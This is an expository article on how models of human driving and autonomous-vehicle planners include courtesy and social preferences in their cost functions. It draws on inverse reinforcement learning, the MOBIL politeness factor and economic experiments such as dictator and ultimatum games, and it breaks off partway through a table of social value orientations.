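# Courtesy and other social preferences in learned models of human driving

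## Background: learned cost functions and social preferences

Engineers build models of human driving to forecast what the people around a self-driving car will do, and sometimes to choose the car's own manoeuvres. Many of these models assume that a driver chooses the action with the lowest cost, usually counting only the driver's own lost time, discomfort and danger. But people sometimes let strangers in and sometimes cut them off, so some researchers have added a term for how a manoeuvre affects others. How much this term explains beyond a purely selfish cost is an empirical question. Economists have long asked a similar question about how people divide money.

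Ana is driving on a highway and wants to move into the lane on her left, where Ben is coming up from slightly behind. She can pull in at once with a small gap, which makes Ben brake, pull in with a larger gap, which lets him keep his speed, or slow down and merge behind him. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) simulated this scene at one-tenth scale with a computer-controlled car in Ana's position. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, the controlled car left a small or large gap depending on how its scoring formula accounted for the other driver. At 0.9 metres per second, a selfish formula made the car accelerate and cut in, while a formula that also counted the other driver's inconvenience made it slow down and merge behind.

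### What a merging driver minimises

A cost function assigns a number to each course of action, and the modelled driver takes the one with the lowest number. Many authors use rewards or utilities instead, which are the same thing with the sign reversed.

The measured ingredients of a cost function are its features. In the selfish version of their formula, Sun and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. For comfort they penalised jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the rate of steering. They also included the distance still to cover to the target lane, and the closeness of surrounding cars, with a penalty that fades exponentially as the distance grows. The total is a weighted sum,

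$$C = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots + \theta_n f_n,$$

where each $f$ is a feature added up over the manoeuvre and each $\theta$ is the weight that says how much the feature matters. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, used a similar list, with extra features for the road's edges, the middle of the lane and the car's heading. Her collision feature is a bell-shaped penalty around the other car, stretched along that car's direction of travel, so that a position just in front of its bumper costs more than a position equally far off to the side.

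The weights determine which manoeuvre Ana chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulling in ahead of Ben has a cost of 4 (1 for jerk and 3 for closeness), while dropping in behind him has a cost of 5 for lost speed and delay. Ana pulls in ahead because the cost is lower. A more nervous driver, with twice the weight on closeness, would drop in behind, because the cost of pulling in ahead would rise to 7.

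A selfish cost function therefore still accounts for other people. Ana's includes a penalty for hitting Ben's car but none for making him brake.

At each moment, the modelled driver works out the best sequence of steering and acceleration over a short stretch ahead, often no more than a few seconds, then carries out only the first step, looks at the road again and replans. Engineers call this model predictive control. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, the horizon was ten steps of 0.1 seconds each. Sadigh gives two reasons for keeping it short: the computation stays manageable, and a car's sensors have a limited range. Replanning lets a modelled driver begin a merge and abandon it if the other car speeds up.

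### Working backwards from behaviour

An engineer can set the weights by hand, adjusting them until the simulated car drives sensibly. But driving is full of nuances that are hard to write down, and different people act differently in the same situation, as *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) warns that a badly specified reward can make a car too timid or too aggressive, both of which are unsafe in real traffic.

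Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recorded behaviour to infer the cost function that would make that behaviour optimal, or nearly so. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces the idea with the example of a self-driving car about to merge onto a congested freeway. The car could use recordings of earlier drivers on entry ramps to learn how a typical driver trades safety against speed. The survey names NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle trajectories filmed on US highways, as a source of such recordings.

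A passenger who sees Ana repeatedly brake and accelerate sharply to gain a few seconds might similarly infer that she puts a high weight on speed relative to comfort. The usual versions of the method assume that drivers are more likely to choose lower-cost manoeuvres than higher-cost ones, which allows for occasional poor choices.

IRL still depends on the engineer's judgement, because a person chooses the list of features and the method can only assign weights to features on that list. If the list has no feature for Ben's inconvenience, any courtesy Ana shows him will appear as weight on something else, most likely closeness to other cars, and she will look like a nervous driver.

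### Counting the other driver

A social preference is a preference about what happens to other people, such as altruism or a dislike of unequal shares. Laboratory study of these preferences grew rapidly in the 1980s with simple games. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another person, who has no say. A player who cared only about their own money would keep all of it, but many players give some away.

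The simplest way to put a social preference into a cost function is to add the other person's cost, multiplied by a number here called the social weight. Suppose Ben's cost is 4 if he has to brake for Ana and zero if she drops in behind him. With a social weight of zero, Ana compares only her own costs, as before, which are 4 for pulling in ahead and 5 for dropping in behind, so she pulls in ahead. With a social weight of one half, the cost of pulling in ahead rises to 4 plus 2, or 6, so she drops in behind. Sun and colleagues used a variant, a courtesy term, which counts only the extra cost that one driver's behaviour imposes on another.

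In the earlier example, the considerate Ana and the nervous, selfish driver behave identically, so an observer who sees a single merge cannot tell them apart. The observer would need situations in which sparing Ben inconvenience and reducing Ana's own risk call for different actions.

### Two drivers who react to each other

Ana's costs depend on Ben's choices as well as her own. In game theory, the study of decisions that depend on one another, a best response is the action that is best for one person given what the other does. For example, once Ana has pulled in with a small gap, Ben's best response is to brake. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each person's action is a best response to the others'.

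The merge has two equilibria of this kind. In one, Ana goes and Ben brakes. In the other, Ana waits and Ben holds his speed. In both cases, neither driver could do better by changing only their own action, and the definition alone does not determine which one occurs.

This ambiguity is one of Sadigh's reasons for not modelling drivers as people who compute an equilibrium. She also argues that finding one takes too much computation and that people do not solve games in everyday tasks. In her model, the human takes the car's plan as given and chooses a best response to it. This is called a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. She concedes that the model would work poorly in adversarial situations but expects it to be good enough for day-to-day driving. The model also favours the car in a merge, because the planner can choose the outcome in which the car goes first, knowing that the modelled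 human will always give way once that is the best response.

### Cars that gained by making people brake

Until the mid-2010s, most planning software for self-driving cars predicted where other vehicles would go, for example by assuming that they would hold their speed, and then kept out of their way. A car that drives like this waits for everyone else to pass before it merges. The approach is physically safe, but it makes the car defensive and hard for others to read.

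Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the fixed forecast with a learned model of how a person responds. They first recorded one driver in a simulator, among other cars that followed set routes, and used IRL to recover a reward function from the recordings. The planner then worked through candidate plans for the car. For each plan $u_R$ it computed the human's best response $u_H^*(u_R)$, and it searched for the plan that was cheapest for the car with that response included:

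$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R\big(u_R,\; u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

The change is clearest in the merge. Sadigh and colleagues found that the car merged behind the person when the planner treated them as a moving obstacle. When the planner used the response model, the car merged ahead because the planner predicted that the person would brake. The car's cost function had no term for that braking, so the planner could rely on it without penalty.

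Ten people then drove against the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the slow-down test they drove markedly slower than in the control condition, though they did not follow the model's predictions exactly. According to Sadigh's thesis, the researchers had added an explicit reward for low human speed in this test, so the result shows only that such a car can make people slow down when rewarded for doing so. The evidence that self-interest alone has the same effect comes from simulated encounters, in which the planner merged in front of a modelled driver to reach its own goal faster. The planner could also produce behaviour that looks polite. When it was rewarded for the human crossing an intersection first, it made the car back up slightly, and significantly more people went first.

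A later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reported that planning with the response model was more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles. Sun and colleagues (2018), whose team shared a member with Sadigh's, argued that selfishness had done little harm while cars only predicted people's movements and stayed clear. As planners got better at exploiting people's reactions, they said, the cars began to cut people off and inch forward at intersections, and the content of the cost function mattered much more. They proposed the courtesy term as a remedy.

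Later work has also challenged the 2016 approach's assumption that a person reacts to the same move in the same way every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that people learned to disregard such a robot within 12 encounters. The researchers then had 20 people drive alongside a simulated autonomous car, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each planner. The leader-follower planner slowed people down or made them yield at first, but by the end participants had found ways to avoid this. A driver whom a car has cut off several times may speed up to block it. So a cost function learned from first encounters may describe later ones poorly, whether or not it has a social term.

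### Motive, prediction and design

Discussions of courteous driving tend to conflate whether people care about each other on the road, whether a model with a social term predicts their driving better, and whether a machine should have such a term. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Some papers treat drivers' motives as obvious. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that most human drivers care about other people's costs as well as their own, particularly when merging into someone else's lane, and that drivers with the right of way most likely care less. Both claims are plausible, but the paper uses them to justify its choice of features and does not measure them. To show that Ana leaves Ben room because she cares about his costs, a study would have to rule out other reasons, such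 as fear of a rear-end collision, habit or respect for the rules.

Prediction is easier to check, and the standard tool is a held-out test, which is a test on data left out of the fitting. Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California, fitted their cost functions to 100 of them and tested them on the other 53. An extra feature gives a model more freedom, which usually improves its match to the data used for fitting even when the feature is worthless, so the researchers treated the better fit on the first 100 only as a sanity check.

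If a courtesy term improved predictions on held-out data, it would be useful to a self-driving car, which can respond to what Ana will do without a correct account of why. The improvement would be weaker evidence about Ana's motives, because the term might stand in for a selfish feature that the researchers left out, such as a dislike of having another car close behind. Sun and colleagues move rather quickly from prediction to motive when they conclude that people are "likely trying to be courteous". People might also care about each other even when the social term doesn't improve predictions, because the weight on closeness has already absorbed its effect.

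What a car should minimise is a design decision that depends only partly on facts about human drivers. Sun and colleagues caution that a cost function learned from people may not be what anyone wants a car to pursue. They suggest that designers could make a car more courteous than human drivers are, especially when it has no passengers. That proposal would stand even if human drivers were thoroughly selfish. Sadigh (2020), by contrast, defends cars that influence people as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, and notes that drivers who nudge into a lane also make others slow down. A car that never made anyone brake might wait a long time at a busy on-ramp. There is also a case for matching human habits, since *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that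 people will come to distrust cars whose objectives do not fit their expectations. A car that yields far more than people do could confuse other drivers as much as one that cuts them off.

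## Courtesy as the extra cost a driver imposes on another

The simplest social cost function adds a share of Ben's whole cost to Ana's own. Some of that cost has nothing to do with her, since Ben may already be stuck in a slow lane. Sun and colleagues wanted to penalise a car only for inconvenience that it causes. They therefore compared the other driver's cost with what it would have been in an alternative situation, and charged the car for the increase:

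$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{court}}, \qquad C_{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{base}}\}.$$

Here $C_{\text{own}}$ is the selfish cost, as before. $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost the other driver ends up with, and $C_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline cost that driver would have had in the alternative situation. The social weight $\lambda$ is zero or greater. The maximum makes the courtesy term zero whenever the other driver ends up better off than the baseline.

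### Cutting in or merging behind

Suppose a computer drives Ana's car. Like Sadigh's planner, it predicts Ben's best response to each plan. It subtracts the baseline from the cost Ben would bear, replaces a negative result with zero, multiplies by $\lambda$ and adds the car's own cost. The car follows the plan with the lowest total.

Take some new invented numbers. Cutting in costs Ana 2 and leaves Ben with a cost of 5, because he has to brake. Merging behind him costs her 4 and leaves him at 3. Ben would have had a cost of 3 in any case, because traffic ahead keeps him below the speed he would like, so the baseline is 3. Cutting in therefore imposes an extra cost of 2 on him, and merging behind imposes nothing. The totals are

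$$\text{cut in: } 2 + 2\lambda, \qquad \text{merge behind: } 4.$$

Ana cuts in when $\lambda$ is below 1 and waits when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two manoeuvres cost the same.

The threshold of 1 depends on the units of Ben's cost function. If an engineer doubled every weight in that function, Ben would drive as before, because the same action would still minimize his cost. But cutting in would now impose an extra cost of 4 on him, and Ana would start to wait at $\lambda = 1/2$. A social weight from one model therefore can't be compared directly with one from another unless both models measure the other driver's cost on the same scale.

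The planner also needs a cost function that captures what Ben minds. With the wrong one, it would adjust its driving to spare him things that don't bother him. Sun and colleagues gave the planner Ben's cost function in their simulations. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same floored difference as a feature for predicting merging drivers, suggests learning the other driver's cost function from recordings too.

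### What the other driver would have had otherwise

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines. In the absent-car baseline, the car is not on the road at all and Ben drives as he likes. In the helpful-car baseline, the car is there but does whatever lowers Ben's cost most, such as braking so that he can change lanes. In the unchanged-course baseline, the car carries on as it was, for example at the same speed, and Ben makes the best of that. If $u_H$ stands for Ben's actions and $u_R$ for the car's, the definitions are

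$$\begin{aligned}
\text{absent car:}\quad & C_{\text{base}} = \min_{u_H} C_H(u_H)\\
\text{helpful car:}\quad & C_{\text{base}} = \min_{u_H,\,u_R} C_H(u_R, u_H)\\
\text{unchanged course:}\quad & C_{\text{base}} = \min_{u_H} C_H(u_R^{\text{prev}}, u_H)
\end{aligned}$$

where $C_H$ is Ben's cost function and $u_R^{\text{prev}}$ is the car's latest control input, held constant over the planning horizon.

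The choice of baseline often makes no difference. In the lane-change simulations, the human driver only wants to keep going at the same speed, and can do so under all three baselines. To separate the baselines, Sun and colleagues simulated a human driver who is about to turn right while the computer-driven car approaches from the left, going straight. The human would turn at once if the car were absent, or if it were helpful and yielded, but would have to slow down and wait if the car held its speed.

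The "courteous" car therefore yields or goes first depending on the baseline. Under the absent-car and helpful-car baselines, making the human wait imposes a large cost, so the car slows down and lets the human go first. Under the unchanged-course baseline, the human was going to wait anyway, so the courtesy term stays at zero if the car drives on. Braking would only raise the car's own cost, so the car goes first.

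Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what the other driver is entitled to. At an ordinary junction without signals, a car going straight on usually has priority over one turning onto its road. The car uses that priority in the unchanged-course baseline and gives it up in the other two. Sun and colleagues call the absent-car baseline very generous. They also doubt that the helpful-car baseline is the fairest, since the car may have a passenger whose needs matter too.

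The unchanged-course baseline has its own weakness, because the planner recomputes it at every step from whatever the car has just done. Once the car has begun to edge into Ben's path, continuing to edge becomes the unchanged course, and the courtesy term covers only what the next step adds. A car could therefore squeeze someone out gradually with little penalty. An engineer could prevent this by fixing the baseline when the encounter starts.

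### When the floor changes the decision

Sun and colleagues considered using the other driver's whole cost as the courtesy term, but rejected it because it would penalize the car for costs it had not caused, which might make it too conservative. This reason is weaker for two of their three baselines. Under the helpful-car baseline, Ben's cost is compared with his cost under the plan that is best for him, so the difference is never negative and the floor never applies. The same is true of the absent-car baseline when only two cars are involved, because the car's presence can only add to Ben's cost. In both cases the courtesy term is Ben's cost minus a fixed number, and subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which one has the lowest total. If Ana counted Ben's whole cost in the example, the totals would be $2 + 5\lambda$ and $4 + 3\lambda$, which are again equal at $\lambda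 = 1$.

The floor does matter under the unchanged-course baseline. Suppose that what holds Ben up is a slow truck, and that he could pass it through Ana's lane if she braked hard enough. This would cost Ana 4.5 and bring Ben's cost down to 2. If she carried on as before he would stay behind the truck at 3, so 3 is the unchanged-course baseline. The helpful-car baseline is 2. With a $\lambda$ of 2, the totals are:

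| Manoeuvre | Ana's own cost | Ben's cost | Total, unchanged-course baseline (3) | Total, helpful-car baseline (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Merge behind | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Brake so that Ben can pass | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under the unchanged-course baseline, Ana merges behind, and no value of $\lambda$ would make her brake for Ben, because the floor removes any credit for improving his position. Under the helpful-car baseline, she brakes, because leaving Ben behind the truck now counts as a cost she imposes on him, even though she would only be failing to help him.

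The reason for the floor comes from prospect theory, an account of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Sun and colleagues treat the baseline as Ben's reference point and conclude that a courteous car should give more weight to not making him worse off than to making him better off.

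This supports giving gains a smaller weight, but the floor gives them no weight at all. Common estimates put the weight of a loss at about twice that of an equal gain. If Ana gave Ben's gains half the weight of his losses, braking for him would lower her total by $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ under the unchanged-course baseline, from 4.5 to 3.5, and she would let him pass. The reasoning also applies prospect theory to only one part of the model, since Ben's own driving still minimises an ordinary cost function with no extra weight on losses.

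### Simulated encounters

All the baselines agree in the lane-change simulations, so these simulations isolate the effect of $\lambda$. The scaled-down cars had a speed limit of 1 metre per second, and could accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. In the slower of the two merges described earlier, the selfish car left a small gap that forced the human driver to brake. A moderate $\lambda$ produced a larger gap and gentler braking, and the highest $\lambda$ produced a gap large enough for the human to maintain speed. The cost imposed on the human fell as $\lambda$ rose.

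Sun and colleagues also simulated a left turn across the path of an oncoming human driver. The selfish car turned immediately and forced the human to brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until the human had passed.

The human drivers in these scenes were computer models that always chose a best response. The simulations show that a planner can turn the formula into recognisably polite manoeuvres, but real people might find some of them odd or react differently from the models.

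A later version changes what the term measures. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, describe courtesy as avoiding interference with another driver's original plan. Their model assigns a probability to each thing the other driver might do, first with the car absent and then with it present. The gap between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

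$$D = \sum_{u} P_{\text{absent}}(u)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{absent}}(u)}{P_{\text{present}}(u)},$$

and the car's courtesy reward is $e^{-D}$, which equals 1 when it changes nothing and falls towards 0 as the disturbance grows. Say that without Ana on the road, Ben would hold his speed with a probability of 90% and slow down with a probability of 10%. If Ana cuts in, the probabilities become 20% and 80%. Then $D$ is about 1.15 and her courtesy reward is about 0.32. If she merges far enough behind him to leave the probabilities as they were, it is 1.

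This measure reflects disturbance more than harm. Once Ben has given up his original plan, $D$ is about the same whether he eases off the accelerator or brakes hard, provided that both were very unlikely before. The cost-based term would distinguish the two cases.

Wang and colleagues simulated a car joining a roundabout, with starting positions taken from recorded encounters. When the car optimised only for courtesy, it kept an average distance of 10.26 metres from the other car, compared with 8.74 metres when it optimised only for its own benefit. The encounters were also slightly shorter, at 4.38 seconds compared with 4.63. The courteous car braked if it started behind the other car and sped up if it started ahead, to leave more room. However, the other car had exact information about what the first car would do, which must have made the encounters smoother than they would be on a real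 road.

### Courtesy to one driver at the expense of another

In one simulation by Sun and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the computer-driven car's lane on a two-way road, so the car has to borrow the oncoming lane, where a human driver is approaching. With only these two vehicles, the selfish car pulls out and makes the human brake, while the courteous car waits. The researchers then add a third vehicle behind the waiting car, close enough to pull out and get in the human's way. When $\lambda$ is high enough, the courteous car backs up and blocks this vehicle until the human has gone by.

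The car reverses because Sun and colleagues used the helpful-car baseline, under which the human passes undisturbed by anyone. The car is therefore penalised for any delay to the human that it could have prevented, even one caused by the third vehicle. Under an absent-car baseline, if the third vehicle would have pulled out anyway, the human's baseline cost would already include that delay, and the car would have no reason to reverse.

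The formula leaves out the third vehicle's cost, so the planner backs towards that vehicle and holds it up whenever this helps the one person whose cost is counted. Sun and colleagues describe the third vehicle as a non-human agent and suggest that such behaviour might suit settings where people have priority over all automated vehicles, but they concede that it may not be practical on real roads. If a person were driving the third vehicle, the car's courtesy to one stranger would make it rude to another, and a larger $\lambda$ would make the rudeness worse.

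In *Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving in Intersection Scenarios using Driver Models*, Speidel, Phan-Huu and colleagues (2020) add up courtesy costs over all the vehicles that merge with the car or cross its path. Their planner predicts several possible futures for each vehicle, with different routes and with or without a stop at the intersection, and weights the courtesy cost in each future by its probability. They also use a different benchmark, which is what would happen if the car stopped before the intersection. They regard stopping as the most courteous manoeuvre but also the one that makes the least progress, so they add a separate cost for lost progress to keep the car from waiting forever.

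Economists would call the cost that a driver imposes on everyone else an externality, and transport researchers have proposed tolls to make drivers pay for it. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, put the same quantity into the reward of automated cars that learn which route to take across a city. For car $i$ it is

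$$m_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(e_j^{\text{with } i} - e_j^{\text{without } i}\big),$$

where $e_j$ is the travel time of vehicle $j$. This is the absent-car baseline applied to all road users at once. It has no floor, so one driver's gain of half a minute cancels another's loss of half a minute. Each car's total cost is its own travel time plus a weight $\beta$ times $m_i$.

Psarou and colleagues simulated the road network of Ingolstadt with 40% of the cars automated. When those cars minimised only their own travel time, other vehicles' trips took 1.7% longer than before the automated cars were introduced. Adding the social term reduced this increase to 1.1% and also shortened the automated cars' own trips on average. Selfish cars that learn at the same time interfere with one another, so some consideration for others benefits them too. Larger values of $\beta$ could shorten human drivers'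 trips further, but lengthened those of the automated cars and of traffic as a whole.

The baseline requires one extra simulation for each automated car on each simulated day, or four million simulations for 400 cars over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues reduced this number by computing the term only for the cars whose route choices most affected total travel time, and got similar results.

### The politeness factor in an older lane-change model

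Traffic researchers had put concern for other drivers into a formula about a decade before the courtesy term. MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", is a rule that decides whether a simulated driver changes lanes. It measures everyone's advantage by acceleration. A driver who can accelerate more in a lane has a clearer road there, and this one number takes account of both the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give the condition for changing lanes as

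$$G_{\text{self}} + p\,\big(G_{\text{new}} + G_{\text{old}}\big) > G_{\text{min}}.$$

Each $G$ on the left is one driver's gain in acceleration, meaning their acceleration after the lane change minus their acceleration now. A negative value is a loss. $G_{\text{self}}$ belongs to the driver considering the lane change, $G_{\text{new}}$ to the new follower, who would be behind that driver in the target lane, and $G_{\text{old}}$ to the old follower, who is behind that driver now. The politeness factor $p$ is the social weight, and the threshold $G_{\text{min}}$ stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial benefit. A car-following model computes the accelerations from each driver's speed, gap and closing speed.

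Say that Ana is behind a truck and Carla is behind Ana, while Ben is coming up in the lane to the left. Moving left would raise Ana's acceleration by 0.8 metres per second squared. Ben's would fall by 1.5, and Carla's would rise by 0.4 because Ana would no longer be in front of her. With a threshold of 0.2, Ana changes lanes if

$$0.8 + p\,(-1.5 + 0.4) > 0.2,$$

which holds for $p$ below about 0.55. If the formula ignored Carla's gain, as a floored courtesy term would, the limit would be 0.4. An Ana with a politeness factor of one half therefore moves left only because doing so helps Carla.

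Whatever the value of $p$, a separate safety rule forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than a fixed limit, which *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) sets at about 4 metres per second squared. Even a completely selfish MOBIL driver therefore can't force someone into an emergency stop. The courtesy formula of Sun and colleagues has no such limit, so safety depends on its weights.

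Treiber and Kesting observe that most other lane-change models correspond to a $p$ of zero. With a $p$ of 1 and no threshold, the case that gives the model its name, drivers change lanes only when the combined acceleration of everyone affected increases. Georgantas (2016), in *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*, points out that a driver with a $p$ above 1 may move into a worse lane if this helps the followers enough. Le Maitre and Prorok (2020), in *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, describe negative values as aggressive, since such a driver counts other people's braking as a benefit. The courtesy term can't represent this kind of spite because its weight can't be negative.

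Researchers often take $p$ from earlier work. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) does so on the grounds that its highway recordings contain too few lane changes to fit $p$ reliably.

MOBIL always compares a lane change with the present situation, in which the driver is still in the old lane. This is similar to the unchanged-course baseline but without the floor, so benefits to other drivers also count. The difference matters when a slow driver is blocking a faster one. According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009), the politeness factor $p$ allows a "pushy" driver to get a slower one ahead to move over. Suppose that moving over would reduce the slow driver's acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared and increase the faster driver's by 0.8, with nobody else affected. With a $p$ of one half, the total advantage is 0.3, which is above the threshold of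 0.2, so the slow driver makes way. Under a courtesy term with the unchanged-course baseline, the slow driver would stay put however large $\lambda$ was, because staying put imposes no extra cost on the driver behind. With the absent-car baseline, staying put would impose a cost, since the driver behind would otherwise have had an empty road, and a large enough $\lambda$ would make the slow driver move over.

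## Concern for others as a weight on their outcomes

The courtesy term counts only the part of Ben's cost that Ana adds. Economists who study social preferences usually put the other person's whole outcome into the formula. In a laboratory that outcome is a sum of money, so they can measure it exactly and test the selfish formula more cleanly than is possible in traffic.

### How people divide money

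In an ordinary dictator game, giving away a dollar always costs a dollar. A gift shows that someone is not perfectly selfish, but does not show much about how they trade their own outcome against another's. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving. They had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous stranger in eight or eleven decisions, and a token could be worth more to one person than to the other. In one decision, a student had 40 tokens, worth 1 point each if kept and 3 points each if passed on. A selfish student would keep all 40. A student who wanted the largest total would pass on all 40, giving the stranger 120 points. A student who wanted equal outcomes would pass on 10, leaving both with 30 points.

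One utility function covers all these cases:

$$U = \big(a\,x^{k} + (1-a)\,y^{k}\big)^{1/k},$$

where $x$ is the student's own payoff and $y$ is the stranger's. With $a = 1$ the student is purely selfish. With $a = 1/2$ and $k = 1$, only the total matters. As $k$ falls towards minus infinity, the smaller of the two payoffs comes to decide everything, and the student equalises.

Andreoni and Miller found that 22.7% of the students were perfectly selfish in every decision, 14.2% always equalised payoffs, and 6.2% always gave the tokens to whoever could get more for them. When the researchers sorted the remaining students by the nearest of these patterns, the three groups grew to 47.2%, 30.4% and 22.4%. More than three quarters of the students were therefore not perfectly selfish, but nearly half were closer to selfishness than to either alternative. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Kariv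 and Markovits, 2005) reports a similarly wide range of preferences from later games with varying prices.

The social weight introduced at the start, a fixed number multiplied by the other person's cost, corresponds to $k = 1$. In these games, someone with a fixed weight would keep everything until a gift was worth enough to the other person, and then give everything away. This describes the equalisers poorly. The mismatch matters less in driving models, where many penalties are squared. Each further bit of braking adds more to Ben's penalty than the last, so even a fixed weight can lead Ana to compromise.

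People who equalise may dislike inequality itself. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wrote this as

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \beta \max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\},$$

where $x_i$ is the person's own payoff and $x_j$ the other's. The number $\alpha$ says how much the person minds having less, and $\beta$ how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that $\beta$ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$.

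Fehr and Schmidt chose the parameters to match the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. Of 875 offers that they collected from earlier experiments, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Responders frequently rejected low offers, as the formula predicts. Someone with $\alpha = 1$ who is offered 30 dollars out of 100 would be 40 dollars behind, so accepting has a utility of $30 - 40 = -10$, while rejecting has a utility of 0.

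The rejections are better evidence against selfishness than the offers are, because a selfish proposer who expected rejections would also offer about a third. Similarly, Ana may make room for Ben only because she doubts he will brake.

Fehr and Schmidt then checked whether people with the same mix of parameters would behave as experimenters had observed in other games. In some of these games, assuming that people are selfish also predicted their behavior well. When several proposers compete for one responder, they bid until the responder gets everything, and Fehr and Schmidt proved that people who dislike inequality would do the same. In public-good games, each player can keep their money or pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Across experiments with 1,042 people, 73% paid in nothing in the final round, as a selfish player would. But in an experiment where players could pay to fine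 one another, which selfish players would never do, roughly 80% paid in everything. The same people had paid in very little when they could not impose fines. The rules of a game can thus make people with social preferences look selfish, so drivers who seem selfish on a crowded on-ramp may not be.

In the dictator game, the formula predicts that people will give either half or nothing, but about 60% of the players in one experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest fixing this with a curved penalty for being ahead.

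Their formula can also be written as a social weight that depends on who is better off. Someone who is ahead puts a weight of $\beta$ on the other's payoff and $1-\beta$ on their own. Someone who is behind puts $-\alpha$ on the other's and $1+\alpha$ on their own, and would pay to bring the other person down. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), left the signs of these weights open:

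$$U_B = (1-w)\,\pi_B + w\,\pi_A, \qquad w = \begin{cases} w_{\text{ahead}} & \text{if } \pi_B > \pi_A\\ w_{\text{behind}} & \text{if } \pi_B < \pi_A \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_B$ is the payoff of the person choosing and $\pi_A$ is the other person's. A person who dislikes inequality has a positive $w_{\text{ahead}}$ and a negative $w_{\text{behind}}$. Charness and Rabin favour what they call social-welfare preferences, in which both weights are positive and $w_{\text{ahead}}$ is larger, so the chooser gives more weight to the other person when that person is worse off.

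They ran 29 games with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one dictator game, player B chose between 400 units for each player and a division of 750 for A and 375 for B. A player who was selfish or disliked inequality would choose the equal division, yet about half of the players gave up 25 units so that A could gain 350. Over all 232 choices in the two-person dictator games, selfishness was compatible with 68%, dislike of inequality with 75% and social-welfare preferences with 97%. Both social models have some automatic advantage over selfishness because they include it as a special case and therefore permit more choices. But social-welfare preferences also did best when a model permitted only one of the two options, predicting 87% of those choices correctly, compared with 64% for selfishness and 46% for dislike of inequality.

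Charness and Rabin fitted one pair of weights to everyone who played as B and got 0.42 for $w_{\text{ahead}}$ and about zero for $w_{\text{behind}}$. On average, people cared about someone worse off and were indifferent to someone better off, though the researchers warn that the fitted values depend on which games they included. The weight also depended on what A had done. The share of Barcelona players willing to give up 25 units for A fell from 48% to 7% if A had first turned down a division of 550 each.

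A driver whom someone has just cut off may lose patience in the same way, but the driving formulas that follow have no term for this. They also don't use separate weights for being ahead and behind. To say that Ana is better off than Ben, a researcher would need a common scale for both drivers' costs. Money provides that scale in the laboratory, but on the road each driver has a separate cost function.

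### Social value orientation as an angle

Psychologists describe how someone weighs their own outcome against another's as their social value orientation (SVO), and usually measure it with questionnaires about dividing money or points. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into a driving model. For two drivers, the first driver's utility is

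$$U_1 = \cos\varphi_1\; r_1 + \sin\varphi_1\; r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's and $\varphi_1$ is the first driver's SVO. The rewards can cover delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars. Schwarting and colleagues use four reference angles:

| Orientation | Angle $\varphi$ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | What the driver maximises |
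|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | The other's reward |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | The sum of the two |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | Their own reward |
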